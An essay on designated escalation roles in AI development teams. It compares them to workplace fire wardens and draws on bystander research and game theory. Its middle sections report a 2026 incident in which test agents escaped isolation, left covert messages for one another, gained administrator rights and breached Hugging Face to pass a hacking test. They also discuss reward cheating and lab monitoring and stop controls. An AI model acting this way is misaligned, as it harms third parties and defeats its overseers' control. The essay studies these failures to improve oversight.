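# Fire Wardens and Other Designated Escalation Roles in AI Development Teams

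## What an escalation role is

An escalation role is a duty that an organisation gives to one named person in a team to receive concerns about risk, judge them, and pass them to someone with the authority to act. Passing a concern up is called escalation, and the person with the duty is the role holder. The role matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Engineers there test new models and work with them every day, so they are often the first to see a model cheat on a task or reach a network it shouldn't have access to. An engineer who sees this usually doesn't have the authority to order anyone to stop, and may not know who does.

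*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on the risk management of older industries to describe the problem. Senior managers make the large decisions about risk, but people several levels below them create and observe it. Each layer of management in between has an incentive to pass on good news, so the managers at the top can end up with "only a small fraction of the information relevant to risk decision-making". The argument rests on general experience, not on measurements from AI companies. The paper proposes a mostly cultural remedy, in which leaders set the tone, staff feel free to speak, and an anonymous channel is available for reports. An escalation role is a more mechanical remedy because it obliges one person in the team to pass the information up.

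Comparing the role to a workplace fire warden helps to explain it, but "fire warden" is not an established job title in AI, and no AI laboratory appears to have used it in a published document. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern and who can stop a run, but did not use the term "fire warden". The closest existing role is probably that of Microsoft's champions, who do this kind of work part-time alongside an ordinary job in a product team.

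### The workplace fire warden

A literal fire warden is an employee with a small safety duty on top of another job. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses the term "evacuation warden" in its *Evacuation Plans and Procedures eTool*, while the city of Central Falls, Rhode Island, uses the more familiar name in *Fire Wardens*. The employer designates the wardens, though *Employee Emergency Action Plans*, a training page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, also allows for volunteers. OSHA's rule of thumb is one warden for every 20 employees, with enough available at all times during working hours. An office of 300 people would need about 15, plus a few more to cover holidays and illness.

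Before any alarm, the warden learns the full layout of the workplace, the alternative routes in case the main one is blocked, the hazardous areas to avoid, and which colleagues will need help getting out. When the alarm sounds, the warden checks offices, bathrooms and other enclosed spaces, leaves last, and closes the fire doors on the way. A headcount follows at the assembly point, and Central Falls assigns it to its wardens. OSHA says the names and last known locations of missing people should go to the official in charge, and warns that confusion at this point can delay a rescue or lead to an unnecessary and dangerous one. Reporting who is missing is the part of the warden's job closest to escalation, because one person has the information and another decides what to do about it.

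British wardens seem to do more between emergencies. Article 18 of the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 requires employers to appoint one or more trained people to help with fire precautions, according to Safesmart's *Who is responsible for fire safety awareness in the workplace*. The wardens' duties it lists include helping with routine risk assessments, spotting hazards and fixing or reporting them, and checking alarms, extinguishers and exits. Safesmart is a commercial supplier, and its list is a guide to common practice more than to the law.

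OSHA treats firefighting as a separate assignment from a fire warden's duty. Some employers ask designated employees to stay behind briefly to operate extinguishers or shut off gas and electricity, and the emergency plan must describe their procedures in detail. The plan also designates a person who has the power to order an evacuation or a shutdown. In a small firm, one employee might hold two of these jobs, but being a warden does not by itself include either of the others.

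The warden also isn't responsible for the building's fire risk. The British government's guidance, *Fire safety in the workplace*, gives that responsibility to the "responsible person", meaning the employer, owner, landlord, occupier or anyone else with control of the premises. This person must carry out the fire risk assessment. A warden who reports a blocked exit has done their job, and the responsible person is accountable if it stays blocked.

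### The four parts of the role in an AI team

In an AI team the role has four parts: a named person, a defined duty, a route upward, and a recipient who must respond.

A named role holder matters because an engineer who is told only that "everyone is responsible for safety" doesn't know whom to approach. Colleagues should know who the role holder is without looking it up, and who covers when that person is away. OSHA's advice to have wardens available throughout working hours is quite relevant here, since training runs and tests can continue overnight and at weekends. The ratio of one to twenty probably doesn't carry over, because it presumably reflects how many people and rooms one warden can look after in an evacuation. In an AI company, the useful unit for assigning the role is the team that sees the same test results.

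A person in an escalation role is responsible for receiving a concern, finding out enough to describe it, judging whether it meets one of the company's written conditions for escalation (an escalation trigger), and passing it on if it does. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes examples of behaviour that a trigger might cover, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer independently), and circumvention of another company's security controls. Other people work out why the model behaved as it did and decide what to do.

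The route upward is a channel the role holder can use without permission from the manager whose project the concern might delay. It could be a telephone number, a ticket queue or a regular meeting, as long as a person receives the concern.

That person must respond within a set time, even if only to say that nothing needs doing. This requirement is easy to leave out because a shared mailbox looks like a recipient, even if nobody is responsible for answering it. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind for alerts from the automated systems that monitor its models. If the staff who receive the most severe alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. Under such rules, a missed response interrupts the project instead of burdening the person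 who raised the concern. For problems that an employee notices, though, OpenAI's published plan so far promises only appropriate triage and escalation, with no time limit.

### Where the comparison breaks

Anyone who smells smoke knows roughly what it means, and drills have made the response familiar. An odd line in a test log is much harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents can behave in new ways that do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour can require specialists from several teams.

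Messages between agents, for example, can be hard to judge. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another, so a message that is intended behavior in one run could be a breach in another where each agent should be working alone, even if the wording is identical. Cheating is also hard to judge. OpenAI reports that it is common in training and that most of it consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. If a role holder escalated every case, people would soon stop reading the reports.

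Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether the early signs of an AI incident warranted a response, whereas fire investigators seldom have to debate whether smoke was a good enough reason to leave. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a summary of the incident and the full technical report. According to the summary, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the technical report has "could have".

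AI companies lack a standard drill, but this is a fairly small gap because they can decide on their responses in advance. OSHA doesn't prescribe one response to every emergency. Employees might gather inside the building for a tornado and outside it for a fire, and some industrial processes need to be shut down in stages. Employers work out these responses beforehand and write them down. An AI company has more possible responses to plan for. OpenAI lists pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, imposing containment measures, notifying affected parties and approving a restart, and it still has to clarify who makes these decisions. The ambiguity of the warning signs is a harder problem, because it calls for judgement, whereas a fire warden mostly needs diligence.

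Acting on a concern about AI can also be much more disruptive than a needless evacuation, which interrupts an office for perhaps half an hour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and said the work that followed came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Role holders and their colleagues know that raising a concern could lead to similar disruption. The British fire warden, who reports a blocked exit on an ordinary day, is a better model for the role than the American one, who sweeps the rooms after the alarm sounds. An AI role holder works mostly before there is any alarm, and sometimes has to persuade people that there should be one.

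### How the role differs from other safety jobs

Other people in and around an AI company also deal with safety concerns, and an invented case shows how their work differs. An engineer is testing a coding model in an environment with no internet access. The task needs a file the model can't reach, and the engineer sees in the log that the model left a note in a shared folder asking whether anyone else has the file. (One of OpenAI's agents did much the same in May 2026.) The test finishes normally and nothing breaks.

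The engineer mentions it to the role holder, who works in the same team. The role holder asks whether models in this test should be able to write to that folder, saves the log, finds that the note matches a trigger about unauthorised communication, and sends a short account to the recipient the same afternoon. The role holder then follows up if no answer comes, and passes the answer on to the engineer.

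The risk owner is the manager who decides what the company does about a risk and answers for the result. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have a designated senior manager as its owner, named in a register that all employees can consult. In the example, the risk owner might suspend the tests until someone closes off the folder, or might accept the risk and let them continue. Campos and colleagues also want the managers who make risk decisions to be separate from the experts who advise them, because deadlines and performance targets influence those decisions. Similarly, a role holder who also answered for the test schedule would have a reason not to report the note, since the report would delay their own work.

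A central safety team would ask whether the same thing has happened in other teams' runs, and whether the company's safeguards cover it. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, a central risk function tracks risks across the company, advises and challenges managers, and prepares information for the board. But it can't act on a note that never leaves one team's log. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, a trade press article from August 2026, raises another weakness, which is that staff can file warnings with a central function and nobody acts on them. The article covers OpenAI's transfer of biological and cyber risk work into the teams that build the systems, although OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the central team. Such a transfer brings the analysts closer to the engineers, but it doesn't by itself create an escalation role, because an analyst in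 a product team may have no duty to pass on what an engineer mentions, and no way to do so without going through the product's manager.

An on-call incident responder deals with events at any hour and hands over to a colleague when the shift ends. At OpenAI, the responders can end the experiment that set off the alert. In the example, nobody would call them unless an automated monitor picked up the note, since every system is still running. The role holder may well lack stop authority, the right to pause work without first getting a manager's consent, but might hear about oddities that set off no alert.

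An ombudsperson is a neutral official outside the chain of management who hears complaints in confidence and tries to settle them. The engineer might go to one if the team's manager had told the engineer to forget about the note, or had turned hostile after the report. The complaint would then be as much about how the company treated the engineer as about the model.

An escalation role is for the more ordinary case, in which nobody has done anything wrong yet and an engineer thinks that somebody should take a look. A person becomes a whistleblower, without being appointed, by reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the ordinary line of management, often to a regulator or the press. The California and EU rules that *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff include protections for people who do this. Campos and colleagues also use the word "whistleblowing"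 for anonymous reports inside a company. The engineer with the odd log has little reason to go outside management, but that would change if managers had learned that such notes were spreading and had then assured a regulator that the test environment was sealed.

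## How early warnings stalled at OpenAI in 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, several groups of OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone stopped the models responsible. A warning can stall because nobody notices the sign, because somebody notices it and judges it tolerable, or because the news never reaches anyone who could act. An escalation role mostly helps with the third problem, so whether one would have helped depends on which failure happened on which day.

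In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing new models as agents, many of which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. One test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full ability. Agents meant to be isolated left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, got onto the internet without permission, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to pass the test. Most of what is public about who at OpenAI knew of this, and when, comes from the company's summary and technical report of August 26.

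### Late May: a team sees the message board

The first message appeared in the package store on May 12. OpenAI says that around May 26 "an internal team" saw an agent using the store as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.

Staff missed roughly the first two weeks of messages, but after the late May sighting, somebody in the company knew about the board for the six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier coverage in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had made the whole affair look like a failure to notice, reporting on August 10 that staff "didn't notice for weeks" while the agents swapped notes.

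OpenAI hasn't named the team or said whom it told. The best guess is that the warning wasn't passed on, because the leaders who dealt with the next stage in July didn't know about the board and OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early signs. But the team may also have taken the messages for another case of cheating and decided they weren't worth reporting. Or each member may have assumed that someone else had reported them, as in the bystander effect.

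The delay mattered because the models were still being trained. OpenAI later found in its records that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. A concern raised in late May might have reached the people in charge of that training while they could still correct the behaviour.

Other employees may have known something too. Fortune (2026) describes research into a German wiki where OpenAI's agents were also posting messages. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, some staff thought the behaviour was serious enough to stop on the wiki, but there is no sign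 that they told the people who encountered it elsewhere.

### June 27: responders let the test continue

On June 27, a security monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The on-call responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

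The responders failed to judge whether the activity belonged in the test. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons, but they may have thought that tracing the hacking alert to ExploitGym explained it, since ExploitGym asks models to hack things. This explained only where the activity came from. The agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, not the network they were running on, and the test didn't call for a message board.

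The situation was also worse than the responders seem to have realised. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package store the evening before, and the earliest date OpenAI gives for its staff finding evidence of this is July 5.

It is also unclear who decided against stopping. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against it, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they determined a stop was unnecessary. If they only advised, someone else received the advice and could have rejected it.

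The June 27 alert is easy to miss in OpenAI's documents. The timeline in the summary skips from June 26 to July 4, and the table of key events in the technical report omits the alert. Some of the coverage is also unclear about it. According to the summary that accompanies *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This combines two events a month apart. The decision to let a run continue was made on June 27, and OpenAI hasn't said what the late May team decided, if it decided anything.

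### July 5 to July 20: the repair and the discovery

The package store failed late on July 4 because so much agent activity was going through it. An alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found a user account the agents had created for themselves and other evidence that they had taken administrator-level control. OpenAI took the store offline that day, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

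OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it only eight days earlier. This is the clearest case in this history of information not being passed on, since two separate groups already had it. It might have been lost between shifts, between responders and their leaders, or between research and security, but OpenAI hasn't said which.

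The leaders saw the incident only as a break-in and repaired it accordingly. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, but investigators don't seem to have asked why agents were writing to each other. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet by another route, and on July 8 they set up a new board. This way of thinking lasted into the following weeks. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack on Hugging Face "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a problem with how its models behaved.

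The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers conducting the test. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs but not on these evaluations.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and, according to The Decoder, blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. (The Decoder, relaying Reuters, says the companies first communicated around July 20, which fits only if the customer enquiry doesn't count.) The alert that led OpenAI to discover its involvement came on July 19 and concerned unusual activity by agents against OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found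 Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

### What a role holder could have changed

A role holder would probably have made the most difference in late May. The team had seen something odd, but nothing had broken and no alarm had gone off, so no responder was coming. Whoever saw the board could have told the role holder, who would have had to send an account to someone required to answer it. This might have taken an afternoon. Even if the recipient had decided to do nothing, the responders of June 27 and July 5 would have had a record to find.

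A role holder could plausibly also have helped on July 5. On-call staff take what they know with them when they go off shift, while a role holder stays with the same team for months. If the evaluation team had had a role holder, the leaders of the response could have asked that person whether the agents had done anything strange recently. This would have helped only if the role holder had heard about the board, and one who worked on a different team from the people who saw it in May might have known no more than the leaders did.

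The attack on Hugging Face was already over when the company disclosed it on July 16. Someone who knew that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet might still have read about an autonomous agent system in the disclosure and become suspicious. That could have brought the discovery forward by a few days and perhaps limited the damage to OpenAI's own network on July 19.

The June 27 case suggests that naming a person to handle warnings doesn't solve the problem. The designated responders were on duty, received the signal, understood much of it, and judged it tolerable. Someone in a designated escalation role might well have reached the same judgment from the same evidence, particularly if they worked on ExploitGym and were used to seeing models hack things.

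Better information or a written rule might have changed the decision. If the responders had known that a team had seen the same board a month earlier, in connection with forbidden internet access, they would have been looking at a pattern rather than one noisy test. If a rule had required them to report any unauthorised communication between agents to a senior person, they would have included their opinion of its seriousness in the report instead of using it to decide whether to report at all. Neither remedy depends much on the responders being braver or more diligent. A role holder would help here mainly by supplying the history and applying the rule.

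Stopping the run also might not have prevented the attack. In early July, OpenAI took the package store offline and interrupted its evaluations, but the agents got out again almost as soon as the work restarted. A pause on June 27 that ended with the same repair could have led to the same result a week sooner. Still, it would have given investigators two more weeks before the attack, and a closer look might have turned up the administrator rights that agents had gained the night before the pause. It is unclear whether investigators would have used the time to examine the agents' behaviour as well as the security flaw.

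The public record doesn't show whether the responders weighed the message board and dismissed it or barely considered it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. OpenAI brought in two independent investigators, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but Forlini reports that it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. The late May sighting, the June 27 advice and the July 5 response all came earlier.

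OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its on-call staff investigated and rightly dismissed that spring. Letting one more test continue may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly if there were hundreds of these alerts, but it looks much worse if there were only three.

### Warnings that reached executives

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face incident because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the two employees, whom the Times didn't name, no new security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces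 the passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

The Times reporters saw the emails themselves, so the exchange seems well established. The emails were about monitoring in general, not the message board, so they don't show that executives knew what the agents were doing. But the employees appear to have been right about monitoring. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

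OpenAI disputes the broader account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story. According to the same summary, employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions.

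The employees noticed the problem, judged it serious and emailed people with the power to act, but the recipients put the release date first. They would presumably have given a designated role holder the same answer. A recipient who wasn't also responsible for the release schedule might have answered differently, and Campos and colleagues recommend this kind of separation between advisers and decision-makers.

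Staff accounts of the atmosphere inside the company differ. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. Two of them had worked on the incident investigation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter, says that until their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They believe that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", and that employees can no longer tell where the limits are. They deny leaking information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but it is relevant to escalation because staff who are unsure what might get them fired have a reason to keep an ambiguous observation to themselves.

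### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main remedy is to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will use severity levels to define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. It will also specify which teams must take part, including security and safety staff, and who makes each decision. For training runs, OpenAI plans thresholds that separate misbehaviour it must contain immediately from misbehaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one. In August, OpenAI said much of this was still to be done.

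The most concrete change is the rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning, so a severe problem could run for up to about an hour before responders pause it. In July, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A pause within an hour would have interrupted them, provided that the monitors had caught the activity early.

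The rule requires responders to justify continuing a run, whereas on June 27 the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. Whether the rule would have changed the outcome that day depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert was accurate, since the agents were scanning the network. But responders had traced the scanning to a hacking test, and might have felt entitled to close the alert because they knew its source. The rule would have forced a pause only if an alert counts as a false positive when nothing improper took place, and not merely when its source is known. The rule also may not have applied, because OpenAI attaches it to the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions, and the June 27 alert came from a conventional security tool.

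OpenAI has also made it easier to carry out a stop. After the discovery on July 20, staff did not report shutting down all work involving the responsible family of models until July 23, and they found one more version still running on July 29. In November the company introduced a central system that tracks its models' work across the research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, connects the launch with an alert that hadn't produced the expected stop. Faster stopping helps only after someone decides to intervene, and the responders on June 27 had not made that decision.

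OpenAI said in August that it was still examining the practices that had shaped its response to the early signals, but it doesn't appear to have published the results by early December. Its September disclosures were about the models instead. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covered six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) described a continuing review of what agents had done to outside websites and services. Neither explains how the late May team responded to what it saw.

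## Why witnesses stay silent and what naming one person changes

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw AI agents leaving each other messages and apparently did not pass the warning on. Social psychologists have studied this kind of silence since the 1960s, mostly by staging small emergencies and recording who reports them. Their experiments suggest that naming one person helps a lot when each witness leaves the report to someone else, but much less when the whole group has decided that nothing is wrong.

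### The smoke-room experiment

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke stream in through a wall vent to see who would tell the experimenter. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms, and others sat in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged.

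75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. According to the essay *Bystander Apathy*, only 10% of the students sitting with actors reported it, and somebody reported it in 38% of the groups of three real participants.

The 38% is the surprising number. A student who sees two people ignoring smoke has some reason to think it harmless, since they might know something. But three ordinary students should be more likely to report it than one. If each had a 75% chance of reporting regardless of company, the chance that none of them would is 0.25 cubed, or under 2%. Five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, and only one of the 24 students across all eight groups spoke up in the first four minutes.

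People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2021) notes that students on their own noticed it in a median of under five seconds, while the first person in a group took 20. Latané and Darley attributed this to manners, since people avoid looking around too much in company. The students who stayed in their seats later said they had ruled out a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two students from different groups decided it was a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

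### Waiting for others and reading their calm

Psychologists usually give two explanations. Diffusion of responsibility means each witness feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Pluralistic ignorance means each witness is privately uneasy but takes the others' calm as evidence of safety, while the others do the same. Either could explain why the students stayed in their seats.

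In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could. Everyone who believed they were the only listener tried to help, 85% of them before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, 31% had tried to help by then. Participants couldn't see one another, so seeing others stay calm can't explain the difference.

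An engineer reading an odd log is often in the same position as the people who heard the seizure. Colleagues may have read the same log, but reports are normally private, so the engineer can't see whether anyone has made one. If the oddity comes up in a meeting, the situation is more like the smoke room. Grace describes hearing an extremely loud bang while standing with colleagues in a foreign city. They remarked on it, joked about it and moved on, while she stayed worried and quietly looked for news on her phone. She suspects that some of the others had been worried too, and relaxed when people answered their jokes with more jokes.

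Naming a person deals with diffusion of responsibility fairly directly, because the role holder can't assume the job is someone else's. It helps less with pluralistic ignorance, since a role holder who sits in the same room sees the same calm faces. But it gives a worried engineer one colleague to ask in private. Grace guesses that the students would have left the smoky room sooner if the experimenters had paired them up and had them message each other, because it is easier to raise a worry with one person than in front of a group.

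### Bystanders outside the laboratory

The 1968 figures probably overstate how often a real emergency goes unanswered. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down in 91% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each extra bystander raised the odds of someone stepping in by about 10%.

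This doesn't refute the bystander effect, the tendency of each witness to act less often when others are present. Philpot and colleagues accept that experiments have replicated it well, and they treat it as a small to medium effect based on a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues. The average clip had about 16 bystanders, and a typical individual had less than a one in four chance of stepping in. When 16 people each have a modest chance of helping, it is still very likely that at least one will.

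An escalation also needs only one person to act, but street fights are a poor guide to whether a company can rely on having many witnesses. Bystanders can easily recognize a fight, see whether anyone has stepped in yet, and join them. A strange message in a log is as ambiguous as smoke, and perhaps five people have seen it instead of sixteen.

Research on employees agrees more closely with the laboratory results. In *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala combined data from a large company with experiments, and found that the more employees there were who knew about a problem, the less responsible each felt for raising it with a manager. That would help explain how a whole team can know something its managers don't. Employees also have reasons to stay silent that the students in the waiting room lacked, such as the worry that objecting might hurt their careers.

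### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can also stay silent when everyone in it understands the problem and chooses sensibly. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N people have all seen a problem. If at least one reports it, everyone gains b; otherwise everyone gains nothing. Each person who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. In an office, c might be an afternoon's work and some embarrassment.

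A lone witness reports, because b − c is better than nothing. With more witnesses, each would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose that they are all alike and can't coordinate, so each stays silent with the same probability q. This is an equilibrium (a state in which nobody could do better by behaving differently) only if reporting and staying silent are worth the same to each witness. Reporting is worth b − c. Silence is worth b unless the other N − 1 witnesses are all silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So

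b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b. Each witness therefore stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that all N stay silent is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If reporting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
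| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

As the number of witnesses grows, the chance that nobody speaks up rises towards 20%, the ratio of what a witness loses by speaking up to what they gain if anyone does. Each new witness makes the others a little less likely to speak up, and this slightly outweighs the chance that the new witness will.

The model alone doesn't fit the smoke-room experiment very well. For five of eight three-person groups to stay silent, the burden of getting up would have to be about 73% as large as the benefit, which is hard to believe of people who think the building may be on fire. More likely, they had convinced themselves there was no fire and saw little to gain by reporting the smoke. The model leaves out that kind of mistake because it assumes that every witness knows the problem is real.

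Still, people seem to reason somewhat like this. The British Psychological Society describes an online economic game that Kyle Thomas of Harvard and his colleagues ran with more than 2,000 volunteers, in groups of two or five. Whether players helped depended on what they believed the others knew, not only on whether others were there. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows that four colleagues have read the log has a reason to wait.

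### What the role has to change

The dilemma also has equilibria in which one particular person always reports and the rest never do. There is one for each witness, and the group has no obvious way to choose between them. Naming someone makes that choice. The role holder then knows that the others will leave reporting to them, so they gain nothing by staying silent and b − c by reporting.

Naming one person works only if b, that person's own gain from preventing an incident, is larger than c, their cost of reporting. The company's gain doesn't count towards b. An incident might cost the company many millions of dollars, while the engineer who prevents it gets a quieter month and perhaps some thanks. The engineer also bears most of the cost of reporting, because they have to write it up, might delay a colleague's test and could look silly. If b is 1 and c is 2, the engineer will stay silent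 whether they are alone, in a group of ten, or the named role holder.

So the company has to change the incentives as well as name somebody. It can lower c by accepting a three-line message and by not holding false alarms against the people who raise them. It can also make escalation an expected part of the job, so that staying silent carries a penalty, s. The role holder then reports whenever b + s is greater than c. An expected report is also less embarrassing, because it shows that the role holder is doing the job and doesn't suggest that they scare easily. Grace makes a similar point about smoky rooms, which people find easier to leave when they have a reason besides their own fear.

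Often the role holder won't have seen the problem, so a witness has to tell them. The witnesses face the same dilemma as before, but mentioning something to a colleague at the next desk is much easier than writing to an executive. If c is a tenth as large as a result, c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the chance that ten witnesses all stay silent falls from 17% to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that much of the role's value could come from this easier first step, and less from the role holder being unusually conscientious.

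### People who agree to watch something

In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) tested whether a small request makes people act. At Jones Beach in New York, an accomplice took a portable radio from an unattended blanket. People nearby who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, having noticed it, more likely to stop it. Moriarty repeated the experiment with a suitcase in New York cafeterias, and those who had agreed were again more likely to intervene.

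The podcast The Science of Success repeats the commonly cited figures from the popular book *Influence*. People who had agreed to watch someone's belongings stepped in 19 out of 20 times, compared with 4 out of 20 when they hadn't been asked. The figures are second-hand and the samples are small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance.

Besides settling who should act, a promise seems to make people more willing to act. In *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) staged thefts near students who were generally sitting alone in a corridor, so they had nobody else to rely on. Yet a pretest found that a prior verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary" for anyone to intervene. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, agreeing to watch must have changed the payoffs, presumably because people dislike breaking their word.

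*Commitment and Consistency*, an encyclopedia chapter by Isenberg and Brauer, reports that people are more likely to follow through on a commitment if they make it in public, take an active step to make it, and don't feel forced. Reminders also help. A manager who asks for a volunteer at a team meeting, and lets people say no, will probably get a better role holder than one who types a name into a spreadsheet.

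The beach experiment differs a lot from work at an AI company, though. The sunbathers agreed to watch particular objects for a few minutes, and they could easily recognise a theft. A role holder has to stay alert for months to something that nobody can describe exactly in advance, and acting on it inconveniences a colleague instead of a thief. The finding about noticing may carry over best, since someone who has agreed to look out for odd behaviour by agents will probably read a log more closely than someone who hasn't.

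### Grace's criticism of the fire alarm

Grace was replying to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm is fairly weak evidence of a fire. It is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody need feel embarrassed about leaving. He expected no comparable event for AI, so people waiting for one would keep waiting despite signs of danger.

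Grace thinks this gets fire alarms wrong. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment, an alarm also rings, but the people sitting with actors still stay in the room. In another filmed test, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do, and many grow increasingly nervous, but they leave quickly once a person in a vest tells them to. She suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people or reaching those who haven't seen smoke, and that large buildings empty largely because somebody in authority expects them to.

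These films are the closest Grace's essay comes to comparing a bell with a member of staff, and they suggest that the member of staff works better. They are demonstrations more than measurements, and the researchers behind the rerun never wrote it up. Some of her other evidence is a collection of tweets about ignored alarms. The person in the vest also had an easy job, since everyone recognised the authority and walking outside takes little effort. An engineer whose teammate suggests pausing a test has much more reason to argue.

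Grace proposes fire wardens as one remedy. At an AI company, the warden would oversee the analysis of how safe different projects are and could tell people to stop working on a project. That is much more power than an escalation role needs. She also wants people outside the situation to write cautious policies ahead of time, because drafting a rule for a future emergency doesn't make someone look frightened. This seems right, and it is a reason to give the role holder a written rule to point to.

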